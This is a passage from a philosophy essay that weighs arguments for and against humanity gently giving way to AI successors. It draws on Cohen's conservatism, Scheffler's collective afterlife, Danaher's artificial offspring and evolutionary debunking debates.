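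Many utilitarians imagine an impartial observer who takes in everyone's experiences equally. Williams thinks anyone who really took in all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in the happiness too. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much comfort, and compares the case to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

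The critics seem to be right here. A judge can weigh people's claims without feeling all their pains, even if no sane creature could bear to feel everything at once. Williams's claim that we can't *care* equally about all suffering is more plausible, but it describes our limits, and an impartial reasoner can allow for them. In any case, loyalty to humanity doesn't depend on showing that the impartial observer is absurd.

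### Whether evolution debunks partiality in particular

Singer also argues against partiality without comparing loyalty to racism. He and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think a narrow debunking argument undermines partiality but leaves impartial concern untouched. The general debunking argument threatens every belief about value equally, so it favours neither side.

They begin from a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It seemed rational to Sidgwick to do what is best for oneself, and equally rational to do what is best for everyone, and he could find no way to decide when the two conflicted. According to de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, evolution can settle the matter in favour of impartiality. The argument goes roughly like this:

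1. We shouldn't rely on an intuition if we can plausibly explain it by evolution or by some other process that doesn't track the truth.
2. Evolution explains why we think we should favour ourselves and our relatives, because ancestors who did so left more descendants.
3. Evolution doesn't explain the principle of universal benevolence, which says that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Helping strangers at a cost to oneself usually leaves fewer descendants.
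4. A better explanation is that we grasp this principle through a general ability to reason. That ability helped our ancestors survive, but it can also discover truths that are no help at all.
5. So we have grounds to trust universal benevolence and to distrust partiality.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane once joked that he wouldn't die for his brother, but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. On average, a brother shares half of one's genes and a cousin an eighth, so saving two brothers or eight cousins would preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose.

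The philosopher Roger Crisp objected to the argument that evolution would favour looking after relatives, which is neither pure selfishness nor universal benevolence, so neither of those is more suspect than the other. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that evolution wouldn't select for pure selfishness, but reply that pursuing one's own interests normally helps one to leave descendants, whereas impartial kindness to strangers doesn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive." Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with an earlier article of theirs, now contrasts the vulnerability of selfish reasons with the stability of utilitarian ones.

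Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants both claims about what evolution can explain but argues that they still don't help. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To get any guidance from it, we have to add something like the belief that suffering is bad, which is among the easiest beliefs to debunk. So if the argument debunks partiality, it also debunks that belief, and universal benevolence no longer gives us any guidance.

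De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed the gap, and suggested that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, we are left with whatever other reasons we had for preferring one to another. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then learn that they all believe he is great because they were brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to their disagreement.

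There are several ways to rescue the belief that suffering is bad, but Kahane argues that each of them rescues partiality too:

- *Deny that evolution explains it.* This is hard to believe. And a tendency to favour one's family would have been useless to our ancestors without some idea of what is good or bad for a family, so selection must have favoured the two together.
- *Say that reason confirms it independently.* Many people say the same about caring more for one's own children.
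- *Take it for granted when answering the debunker.* We can't show that eyesight is reliable without trusting it at some point, so perhaps we may also trust our firmest moral convictions. But for many people, those include convictions about family.
- *Give up realism.* Debunking arguments need it, so the argument against partiality fails as well.

One more reply might separate the two beliefs. Perhaps we don't need an intuition to know that pain is bad, because we can feel that it is. Kahane responds that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is objectively bad, and that evolution could still explain how we get from one to the other. Many people won't be fully convinced, since we hardly seem to infer that agony is bad. Appealing to what we feel is probably the utilitarian's best option, but it would require abandoning the claim that we know the basic truths of ethics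 by reason alone.

Loyalty to humanity has a further defence, which Kahane doesn't discuss. Singer and de Lazari-Radek expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, relatives, people who return favours and members of a small group, typically of no more than 200. They wouldn't expect it to produce concern for outsiders, who make up nearly all of humanity. By their own test, then, evolution doesn't directly explain loyalty to eight billion people.

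They could answer that loyalty to humanity is a tribal instinct stretched to cover the whole species. But universal benevolence could then be the same instinct stretched further. Crisp suggested something similar, and they rejected it because evolution wouldn't produce concern for strangers outside the group. Someone loyal to humanity can give the same answer, so the narrower argument doesn't count against that loyalty any more than against universal benevolence.

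### How much loyalty can justify

Savulescu later worked with Kahane and the philosopher Jonathan Pugh on what else could distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism, if the absence of a false theory doesn't. Their paper, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016), is more sympathetic to this loyalty than his reply to Williams was. They start from the common view that you may save your drowning brother even if you could have saved two strangers instead. You may not do this for someone merely because he is of your race. They suggest that partiality is justified when it rests on a relationship that is valuable for its own sake.

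They test whether membership of humanity could be such a relationship by changing Williams's burning building example. One room holds a permanently unconscious human, and another holds a benevolent alien with all the mental capacities of a person. They think you must save the alien, so being human can't matter more than being a person. If the human is conscious too, they find it plausible that you may save the human, because humans share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and the alien had no part in it.

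A shared history gives loyalty to humanity a basis other than genetics, but races and nations have histories too, and people have used them to justify a great deal of cruelty. Loyalty to humanity probably stays respectable more because of its limits than because of its basis. Favouring your brother, for example, doesn't entitle you to rob his neighbours. Pugh and colleagues likewise hold that partiality for humanity gives us reasons only after we have met our stricter duties to persons who aren't human, and that those reasons are weak.

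Even a weak reason may be enough to refuse to create AI successors. The alien in the burning building already exists and will die if you choose the human. Successors nobody has built have no such claim on us, so the woman who refuses to create them isn't abandoning anyone. Shiller would say that the better lives they could lead still count, as better lives for future humans would. But that makes her more like someone who has children of her own when others could have happier ones, and few people think doing so requires a strong reason.

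This mainly permits her to prefer her own kind. Shiller already allows that people may have a right to go on having natural children, so the two disagree about less than it first appears. She can deny his further claim that dying out would be the good and decent thing to do, because a decent person can be loyal to her own kind. But if her neighbour understands all this and feels no such loyalty, she can't show him that he has overlooked anything. To do that, she would have to say what is worth keeping about human life, beyond the fact that it belongs to her own kind.

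## What would have to be kept, and whether AI successors could carry it on

The woman who refuses the successors would probably say that "our values" are what is worth keeping about human life. Cohen's argument may not cover those. Cohen wanted to protect valuable things, such as a statue or a college, but by "values" the woman means the attitudes people have towards such things, or the standards by which they judge them.

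A valuable thing can be lost without the value being lost, and vice versa. If an opera house burns down, a valuable thing is gone, but everyone who loved opera still loves it. That value starts to die out when people lose interest in opera, even if the building, scores and recordings survive.

In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, the philosopher John Danaher starts from the premise, citing Cohen, that we ought to maintain our current set of values even if a different set would be superior. He doesn't defend this premise, but argues from it that we should prioritise drugs and implants that would help people keep up with AI. In one of his examples, a surgeon has spent a lifetime mastering precise hand movements, and her hospital replaces her with a robot that is more precise and never gets tired. Danaher thinks the hospital could have spent the money on drugs that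 steady human surgeons' hands.

But the surgeon still values surgery as much as ever, which is why losing it hurts. She has lost a skilled activity and her place in it, which is the kind of valuable thing Cohen had in mind. So the example supports Cohen's original principle more than Danaher's extension of it.

Danaher also mentions a reviewer's puzzle. Some people might value constant change, and keeping their values would mean continually getting rid of what they have. He sets this aside because hardly any conservative would value this. Still, the example shows that preserving values and preserving valuable things can require opposite policies.

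The woman therefore has to be more specific. She might want to keep the people now alive, humanity as a whole, the practices people take part in, or the attitudes themselves.

### Living people

Nebel offers a principle that fits people especially well. He begins with what he thinks is a mistake by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who treated goodness as a single property found in many things, much like mass. Replacing a three-gram object with another three-gram object loses no mass. If people contained goodness in the same way, replacing one person with an equally good one would lose nothing, and refusing a better replacement would seem wrong.

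Nebel rejects this picture and distinguishes two kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake. This isn't a quantity that anyone could try to increase. A thing may also have a *good* of its own, meaning that events can go better or worse for it. Each person's good is separate, so a benefit to you doesn't cancel a harm to me. Nebel combines the two in what he calls object-affecting conservatism:

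*If a thing has status-value, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, being preserved is good for it, even if we could replace it with something no less worth caring about for its own sake.*

This favours existing things. Suppose killing Ann would let us create Bea, who would be happier. Ann's death is bad for Ann, because her life would have gone better overall if she had lived longer. But many philosophers hold that existing can't be better for someone than never existing, because if Bea never exists, there is no Bea for whom that is worse. So concern for Ann gives us a reason to keep her alive, while concern for Bea gives us no matching reason to create her.

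The principle also deals with some cases that troubled Cohen. A pleasant sensation is good for the person who feels it but isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so we can exchange it for a better one. A chalk drawing may be worse off if someone rubs it out early, but not if it fades when the artist meant it to.

This principle strongly protects living people. It explains why it would be wrong to kill them to make room for happier AIs, even if total happiness went up. But in gentle succession nobody dies early, so the principle counts against it only if the last people's lives go worse. People who would have been born in 2100 get no protection, because never existing isn't bad for them.

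Concern for existing people might count against having children. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) note in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's view appears to favour extending and improving existing lives over creating new generations. If living people were the only thing worth keeping, the ideal future might be one in which they lived as long as they liked and nobody, human or artificial, took their place, which few opponents of AI successors want.

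Whether Nebel's principle could protect a species depends on which things have a good of their own, and he leaves that question open. He prefers a broad answer, on which water is good for a plant, bulldozing is bad for an ecosystem, and lasting longer is good for a friendship. On that view, dying out might be bad for humanity even if it were bad for no individual human. But Nebel also thinks that a conversation or a musical performance has a proper end, and that prolonging it past that point needn't be good for it. Someone who sees humanity as a stepping stone could say the same about us. This disagreement would be hard to settle because humanity, unlike a piece of music, has no composer whose intentions we could consult.

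The principle fits values even less well. It is hard to say what would be good for the attitude of admiring courage, as opposed to good for brave people or their admirers. Attitudes seem more like pleasure, which is worth having for the sake of the people who have it.

### Humanity as a whole

The woman may reply that she wants to preserve humanity, whoever belongs to it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and the philosopher Johann Frick for the view that humanity itself is something to conserve. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final (noninstrumental) value, and that sustaining it is the right response to this value.

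These reasons lead to different conclusions when we compare two histories. In one, many trillions of people live at the same time and then humanity dies out. In the other, the same number live over a much longer period. If only the number of happy lives matters, the longer history is no better. If humanity has final value, we have reason to prolong it. Frick argues that this isn't also a reason to have more humans alive at any one time, since we can cherish a thing without wanting more things like it.

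Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that this conflates humans with humanity. There is only one humanity, she argues, so nobody could want more of it. And if we can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we can respect it while humanity dies out. But her own comparison with a forest seems to answer the objection. Trees die, so anyone who wants the forest to last has to want new trees, but needn't want a second forest or a denser one. Similarly, someone who cherishes humanity can want children in every generation without wanting as many as possible.

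Pugh and colleagues have a more basic doubt. What exists, they say, is a lot of particular people, and it isn't clear that an abstract "humanity" exists as well. The forest helps here too, since nobody thinks forests are mysterious because they consist of trees. But we still need to know when humanity would have ended, and Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which humans survive but humanity arguably doesn't:

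- *Last Man Standing.* After a catastrophe, a few people, perhaps one man and one woman, can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
- *The Stupid Virus.* A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- *Hell on Earth.* Every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

If these cases count as the end of humanity, then belonging to the species isn't enough for humanity to continue. But if humanity consists only of abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would be extinct if AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord accept that humanity could continue without humans, and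 define it broadly enough to include a suitable AI civilization.

This is the conclusion the woman wants, but a definition can't show that losing humanity would be bad. To explain why human bodies matter, Finneron-Burns suggests Williams's answer, that it matters *to us* that our own kind does these things. This again appeals to loyalty, so it won't persuade a neighbour who doesn't feel it.

Making flourishing part of the definition also oddly implies that if a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It seems simpler to say that humanity existed throughout, in a terrible state. We can still agree with Frick that the reason to sustain humanity is a reason to sustain it "in a flourishing state", not to keep it going however miserable it is.

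Frick names what is special about humanity, in a list quoted by Finneron-Burns that includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Finneron-Burns thinks that people who value humanity for such things seem not to be concerned about humans at all, and should perhaps make sure that machines have these capacities before we die out. But that treats humanity as a vessel for its capacities, which Cohen objected to. Our capacities may explain why humanity deserves to be cherished without making everything that shares them a substitute, just as with the qualities of a person we love.

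If this is right, gentle succession would destroy something that Cohen's principle protects. How much humans hand down to one another would also matter a great deal. Frick imagines each generation starting from scratch, with no idea that earlier ones existed. The species would survive, but he thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

### Practices and traditions

Such generations would lack languages, crafts, religions and sciences. Altshuler connects our need to hand such things on with our mortality. We can accomplish very little in one lifetime, so it makes sense to choose projects that we can pass on.

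In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that any impartial reasons will probably become, in time, reasons to hasten its end. If that is right, the case for continuing the species depends heavily on whether only humans could carry on those attachments and projects.

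Practices also change constantly, so we need some way of telling which changes would end them. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain what it is, though not exactly *as* it is. Pugh and colleagues develop this into the idea of organic change, which respects existing value by continuing a thing's form and function and preserving people's sense of a shared history with it. The move from quills to typewriters to computers didn't threaten the identity of All Souls, but turning the chapel into a gym would. The speed of a change doesn't settle whether it is organic. The college could install electricity tactfully in a week, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would be out of place however slowly it went up. They admit that the idea is opaque and that there will be many borderline cases.

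They also argue that history matters more than mere existence. Suppose Michelangelo could have made an even finer statue, *Eve*, by destroying his *David* and reusing the material. Many people today would want to keep *David*. Now suppose he has enough material for both, finishes *Eve*, and immediately thinks of a still better statue that would require destroying *Eve*. Replacing *Eve* seems much easier to accept. It exists just as much as *David* does, but people have not known and admired it for centuries.

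This makes old practices good candidates for protection. But the test doesn't depend on what the participants are made of. Most people who speak English today don't have English ancestors, and English is still a living language. If AIs learned a practice from the people who already had it, and continued its form and function, they might be its next generation of participants.

### The attitudes themselves

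A practice can also die because people stop caring about it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears that people would no longer care about things they now value after radical enhancement, meaning changes that would take their intelligence or lifespan far beyond the human range.

In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies discusses Agar's example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens replace humans with "pod people", who have no troubling emotions and care above all about converting everyone else. Agar accepts that pod people are satisfied and that being one isn't objectively bad, but he thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards, because some things are valuable to us *as humans*.

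Davies agrees that such fears can be reasonable, but thinks this depends on how important a value is to the person who has it, and that species is irrelevant. A young radical might worry that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is well within the human range, yet she has reason to resist the change, and perhaps even to make her future self's ambitions harder to satisfy. Someone who longs to be rid of emotions, on the other hand, might lose little by joining the pod people.

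Davies also thinks Agar exaggerates how much people would change. A woman with a greatly enhanced mind might abandon Bach for music we can't imagine, but she would probably still love music and could share that love with her husband. Even so, some losses are worth resisting, including gradual ones. Davies describes a couple who go into politics deeply in love and end up, years later, in a marriage of convenience. They regret nothing and think their younger selves were naive. He thinks that if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reason to prevent it.

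That reason isn't decisive. Agar is worried only about very powerful enhancements, whose benefits may be large enough to outweigh the loss.

Succession doesn't make anyone go through this kind of change. In the gentle version, the last people die still loving their friends and their music. The successors may never have cared about either, so those values could disappear without anyone having changed. Davies's account depends on what matters to the person who would change, so it is little help in judging whether that outcome is bad.

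The attitude of valuing something often wouldn't need to be kept. It seems worth keeping mainly when the thing valued depends on it. A doctor who cares about curing malaria wants patients to be well and hopes that one day nobody will have to think about the disease. She doesn't need later generations to share her concern. Songs, however, lose most of their point if nobody enjoys them. Caring is therefore part of what keeps a practice alive, and usually not a further thing to preserve.

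Cruel and unjust attitudes aren't worth preserving. Nebel points out that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so nobody has reason to want it to do well. The same is true of racial contempt, however many people have felt it.

Cohen's own remarks are less tidy. He wouldn't have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. His example was envy. Pugh and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't amount to a general objection to improving human nature:

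- Cohen's own luck egalitarianism seems to support enhancing people who were born with fewer talents.
- Some enhancements preserve what we value. Charles's pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte, and therapy hasn't helped. If he takes a drug that reduces envy, he loses a bad trait and may save the marriage.
- Improving something isn't the same as replacing it. An adulterer who trades his wife for someone more charming is disloyal to her, but Charlotte isn't disloyal to Charles when she hopes he will become less envious.

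They accept that we might have reason to reject a radical break with human life as it has been, such as engineering every future baby to be female.

Their argument probably succeeds against a ban on enhancement, but successionists can't use it, because making people less envious improves something that exists, while AI successors would replace it. Shiller expects improving humans to be harder than building successors, but the distinction between improving and replacing is a reason to try improving humans anyway. It also means that humans could give up cruelty and still be what Cohen wanted to keep.

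### Danaher's artificial offspring

If practices and the people who care about them are what matter most, AIs might be able to take over. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they could even be better heirs than children. By "artificial offspring" he means constructed beings with minds and values like ours but without many of our biological weaknesses. His model is Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. The argument builds on Scheffler's conjecture that much of what we do would seem less worthwhile without a human future:

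1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

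Scheffler's collective afterlife consists of human beings, but Danaher widens it to include "human-like" ones. He appeals to the infertile world, where people would despair at the end of everyone's family line and not only their own. He infers that being the parents of future people can't be what matters to us, and concludes that we need heirs who think as we do and share our projects and values, whatever their genes. But all the missing children in the example are human, so it shows only that future people needn't be *our* children, not that they needn't be human.

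Danaher gives several reasons to think artificial offspring would be superior. They could pursue science, art and morality without illness or exhaustion. They could survive long journeys through space, and so continue our projects after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Women wouldn't have to bear them, and the offspring might not need to feel pain. Danaher claims only that we have good reason to consider creating them, and is happy for people to keep having children too. But if he is right, successionists can answer the worry that replacing humanity would deprive the last generations of the future they depend on.

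These advantages are in tension with the likeness the argument requires. Danaher says the offspring mustn't be drastically different from us, or they might stop caring about our projects. But removing our weaknesses also removes the point of some projects. One of Scheffler's main examples is the search for a cure for cancer, and heirs who can't get cancer wouldn't need one.

Danaher replies that artificial offspring would still be vulnerable to accidents, violence and loss of power, and that the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering don't depend much on biology. This is convincing for mathematics but less so for art, much of which is about birth, sex, ageing and death.

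Danaher also reruns Scheffler's doomsday case. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings who share our outlook, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after you die. Danaher expects you to feel much the same dismay as in the original, and concludes that we could be equally invested in artificial heirs. But we would probably also be dismayed to hear that a distant alien civilization was about to perish, even though its survival wouldn't make it any more worthwhile to write a dictionary of a dying human language. A better test would begin with the infertile world and add the artificial heirs. If people there recovered their interest in their work on learning that beings like Data would continue it, that would be strong evidence for Danaher's conclusion.

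It is also unclear whether AI successors would feel anything. Danaher argues that we can only infer other people's consciousness from their behaviour, so we should judge artificial offspring in the same way. But we don't rely on behaviour alone with children, who have the same kind of brain as we do and came into existence in the same way. An AI trained on human writing might act as if it had feelings only because it learned from people who did, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that it feels anything.

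Danaher's reason for creating these beings concerns the meaning of our lives, not theirs. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, suggests that we might think it wrong to bring people into existence to sustain our own values, because we would be using them merely as means. He has in mind people whose lives would be barely worth living, so the objection is much weaker for happy artificial offspring. But it would still be troubling to design minds that had to love whatever we love. Parents also try to pass on their enthusiasms, but children sometimes reject them. Artificial heirs that couldn't do so would be more like a record of our preferences than like descendants.

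### What Scheffler's attachments ask of an heir

Cholbi reads Scheffler as hoping that later generations will preserve our values, or at least values that causally descend from them. But causal descent alone is far too weak a requirement, because the puppet shows in Soares's parable also descend from us, and nobody attached to human life would be glad to leave the world to them.

Scheffler's four kinds of reason require different things of a successor. Reasons of reciprocity may be the easiest for AIs to satisfy, since AIs could depend on us for their existence and complete what we began.

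Reasons of interest require heirs who can use or appreciate what we leave them. Altshuler argues that artists and philosophers usually work for an audience, because only other people's appreciation shows the quality of their work. He suspects that this appreciation must also last, or the work might as well have been a fad. AI successors that indexed every novel but enjoyed none of them would not provide this appreciation.

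Reasons of valuation are stricter, because they require heirs who will themselves sing and celebrate, and who would mind if these things disappeared. AIs could meet this requirement only if they valued things in Scheffler's full sense, which includes being open to joy and grief.

Love of humanity is the one reason for preserving it that AI successors probably can't satisfy. A woman who has lost her daughter may be touched when a neighbour's child takes the daughter's place in the orchestra, but this doesn't bring her daughter back. If people love humanity in anything like this way, they will still have something to mourn if AIs replace it, however well the AIs carry on its music and science.

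### A singing tradition with artificial heirs

In a hypothetical valley, people sing in three parts at funerals. Nobody has written down the middle part. Singers learn it by standing next to older singers, make some of it up, and argue about how slowly their grandparents sang it. The last singers are now old, and they can leave the songs to either of two kinds of AI.

The archivists have perfect recordings of every performance. They can reproduce any of them on request, or produce a new song in the same style, but nobody makes requests after the last human dies.

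The singers learned the songs from the old people by standing among them. They improvise the middle part, teach it to newly made AIs and have their own quarrels about tempo. They are sorry when a song falls out of use, and some of them work hard to bring it back.

If a song is valuable for its own sake, the archivists' recording preserves it about as well as a score does, and somebody might one day revive the tradition from it. But the singing has ended, just as a language is dead when only recordings of its speakers are left. The archivists may correctly classify the songs as valuable, but they don't value them in Scheffler's sense, because they see no reason to sing and nothing that happened to the songs could upset them.

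The tradition plausibly survives in the case of the singers. Its form is recognisable and the line of teaching is unbroken. Its function has shifted, because the AIs don't die as people do. They might sing in memory of the valley's people, or when one of their own shuts down for good. Human traditions have survived similar changes. Many people who love Bach's church music don't share the faith he wrote it for, but they are still part of its history.

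Other AIs could learn the songs, love them for a while and then, like Davies's enhanced listener, move on to music far too complex for any human to follow. The love of music, a human value, would survive, but the valley's tradition wouldn't. This could satisfy someone who wanted only to preserve human values, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who loved these particular songs.

The old people would find it hard to know which kind of AI they were dealing with, because the archivists could imitate enthusiasm and grief well while humans were listening. Better evidence would come from what the AIs did when nobody asked them to sing, and from what they would give up to keep a song going. Even that wouldn't be conclusive if their designers had trained them to do those things.

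If the old people could be sure, though, the tradition would give them no reason to reject the AI singers as heirs. It wouldn't give them a reason to die out either, since their grandchildren could sing with the AIs. If the woman who refuses wanted only the singing to continue, she could leave it to AIs who loved it, but that wouldn't be enough if she also wanted there to be people in the valley.

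## Whether the conservative reasons survive debunking of where our values came from

A successionist could accept that the woman wants people in the valley and ask why she thinks it would be good to have them there. She finds human life precious, but natural selection would have made her find it precious whether or not it was. She can defend human values without believing that they are better than the successors' values, but she may still need other beliefs about value, which also come from natural selection.

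No philosopher seems to have checked Cohen's and Scheffler's arguments against Street's, premise by premise. The check below is therefore a reconstruction from works written for other purposes, and neither Cohen nor Scheffler put his argument in quite this form.

### The premises a debunker can reach

Nebel states Cohen's principle as a conditional about things that are noninstrumentally valuable. Applied to the gentle version of succession, it gives this argument:

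1. Human life, with its practices and traditions, exists.
2. It is noninstrumentally valuable.
3. If an existing thing is noninstrumentally valuable, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value.
4. Gentle succession wouldn't preserve human life.
5. So we have a reason not to choose gentle succession.

The first premise is a plain fact, and the fourth follows from what gentle succession is. But a debunker can challenge the second, which we can call the value premise, because we would probably believe it even if it were false. The third premise is also a belief about reasons, and the origin of our preference for what already exists is a separate question.

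None of the premises in Cohen's argument compares humans with AI successors, so someone could keep them all while giving up the belief that human life is better than any alternative. She might do this after learning that evolution has made us flatter ourselves about our importance. Similarly, a man who learns that he thinks his home town's cheese is the best in the world only because he grew up there should lose confidence in the ranking, but he has no reason to think the cheese is bad. A global debunking argument, however, also explains away the belief that human life has any value.

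Scheffler's argument, based on Nebel's statement of the principle behind it, looks like this:

1. People value human life and much of what goes on in it.
2. These things are worth valuing.
3. If we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something as good or better.
4. Gentle succession wouldn't preserve these things.
5. So we have a reason not to choose gentle succession.

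The first premise is now about psychology, and an evolutionary explanation of why people value human life, if anything, supports it. This is only a small advantage over Cohen's argument, because the second premise is as vulnerable to debunking as Cohen's value premise. The first premise might also stop being true of someone who accepts the debunking argument, because valuing a thing in Scheffler's sense includes believing that it is valuable. If the woman gives up that belief, she may still feel attached to human life, but she no longer values it in the sense the argument requires.

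Nebel's own principle has the same weakness, because it protects only things worth caring about for their own sakes, and someone has to judge which things those are.

Loyalty needs less:

1. Humans are my own kind.
2. Within limits, people have reason to favour their own kind.
3. Gentle succession would bring my kind to an end.
4. So I have a reason not to choose it.

Only the second premise is evaluative, and it doesn't say that humans are valuable. A global debunking argument still applies to it, because it is a belief about reasons. Someone who merely prefers humans, without claiming that her preference gives her a reason, has no such belief for the debunker to undermine.

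Street concludes that the dilemma arises for any cause of our values, not only evolution, that meets two conditions: the cause has influenced us so widely that we would be badly misled if it distorts our values, and some other explanation of our values is better than the one on which the cause tracked the truth. Culture may well meet both conditions, so a conservative may not escape the dilemma by pointing to things that evolution didn't lead us to value, such as opera or Oxford colleges.

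Culture gives the defender a slightly better reply. People kept Mozart's operas in the repertoire and forgot hundreds of others, and a natural explanation is that Mozart's were better. It is more believable that cultural selection tracks real value in this way than that natural selection does. But the tastes people used to choose among the operas also had causes, so those tastes may be open to debunking too.

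### If value depends on attitudes

Street's own solution is to give up realism, and a conservative can do the same. In Street's picture, nothing was valuable until living creatures began to value things. They valued certain things because creatures who did so tended to survive, not because they had noticed value already in the world. On this view, the origin of human values doesn't count against them.

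Street calls the theory constructivism, and Greif (2025) explains it in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*. A person's standpoint is everything that person values. A claim about what the person has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the rest of the standpoint, given the facts. The rules of scrutiny come from what it is to make a judgement at all. For example, if a man says that he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but sees no reason whatever to catch it, he hasn't really judged that he must be home.

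In one of Street's examples, which Greif discusses, one simple organism values only its own survival and another only its own death. When they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither organism's values are mistaken, but the first would be making a mistake if it ate the plant because it didn't know about the poison.

The woman's standpoint includes her love of her family and the valley's songs, and her belief that human life is worth keeping. She then learns that natural selection explains much of this. For a constructivist, that is one more fact to take into account. It would count against her belief only if she also thought that values with such causes were worthless. Hardly anyone could think that consistently, because they would have to reject all their values, including whatever made them want well-founded ones.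 So the value premise can be true for her, and both conservative arguments can succeed.

Cohen's account of particular valuing was meant to give everyone a conservative reason, even a visitor from another planet. On a constructivist view, the visitor has that reason only if the visitor's own attitudes support it, so Cohen's position moves much closer to Scheffler's.

Successionists can acquire reasons in the same way. Street thinks that when a person's values conflict, the ones they hold most strongly should come first. So a successionist who cares more about ending misery than about anything distinctively human, and would still do so after reflection, has reason to favour the successors and isn't making a mistake. Greif argues that the theory is really a kind of individual relativism, and in this case it looks like one. Two neighbours might have opposite reasons, and we could learn how many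 people have reason to keep humanity only by finding out what they would value on reflection. Surveys in which most people call extinction bad are only weak evidence about that.

Conflict between humans and successors would be harder still. Street describes two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties, each because of its own attitudes. They aren't contradicting each other, and neither can properly accuse the other of a mistake, but they might still have to fight. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines that one community's norm favours killing one person to save five, while the other's favours letting the five die. Even if both communities knew everything about both norms, they would still disagree about what to do. Humans and AI successors who wanted the same planet would be in much the same position, and learning that both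 sides had good reasons wouldn't help them divide it.

Constructivism seems to imply that an imaginary Caligula who loves torture, and whose values are completely consistent, has a reason to torture people. Most of us can't believe that, and this is a familiar objection to the view. Similarly, on this view, successors who consistently valued nothing but puppet shows would make no mistake in clearing us away to put them on. A constructivist can answer that we would make no mistake in stopping them, and that "wrong by our standards" is the only kind of wrong there has ever been. This answer is consistent, but if the woman refuses the successors because she thinks human life *really* matters, she may feel that it gives up what she was defending.

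Greif also objects that constructivism doesn't let us evaluate the distant past and future. But the woman only has to decide what to do now, and many of her present attitudes are about what happens after her death, like the attitudes people rely on when they make wills. The objection would matter a great deal if she wanted to show that AIs living in the year 3000 would be wrong not to miss us.

The more serious difficulty is that constructivism might be false. That it would rescue conservatism is no evidence for it. Street thinks evolution provides the evidence, but Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that it mostly doesn't. He thinks we can accept that evolution profoundly shaped our judgements about what we ought to do and still learn very little about what ultimately makes them true. If he is right, a conservative needs either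 a separate argument for constructivism or a defence that realists can use.

### Replies that keep realism

Some realists look for a third factor to explain our knowledge of value, one that connects our beliefs with the truth even though neither produces the other. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good guide to a coming storm because low air pressure causes both.

The best-known version comes from the philosopher David Enoch, who assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors to think well of whatever helped them survive. On that assumption, many of the things they thought well of really were good. Their beliefs would then match the truth without extraordinary luck, even though selection never responded to goodness.

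This modest reply suits a conservative unusually well, because Cohen's argument needs only the premise that human life is valuable, which the reply can restore. "Somewhat good" is far too weak to show that human values are better than the alternative, and the survival of AI successors might be somewhat good too.

But this assumption is nearly the same as the premise it is supposed to restore, so anyone who doubts that human life has value will also doubt that its survival is good. Other creatures could reason in the same way. Street's lion-like people could assume that it is somewhat good for males to kill their rivals' young, and then explain why selection had led them to true beliefs. AI successors could assume that whatever their training rewarded is somewhat good.

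The philosopher Katia Vavova has a reply to the charge of circularity. To show that selection has probably made our beliefs about value mistaken, debunkers must assume something about what is really valuable, and if they may make such assumptions, so may we. This reply works well against the claim that we are probably wrong. It works less well against someone who says only that we would be just as confident if we were wrong, and that this should bother us.

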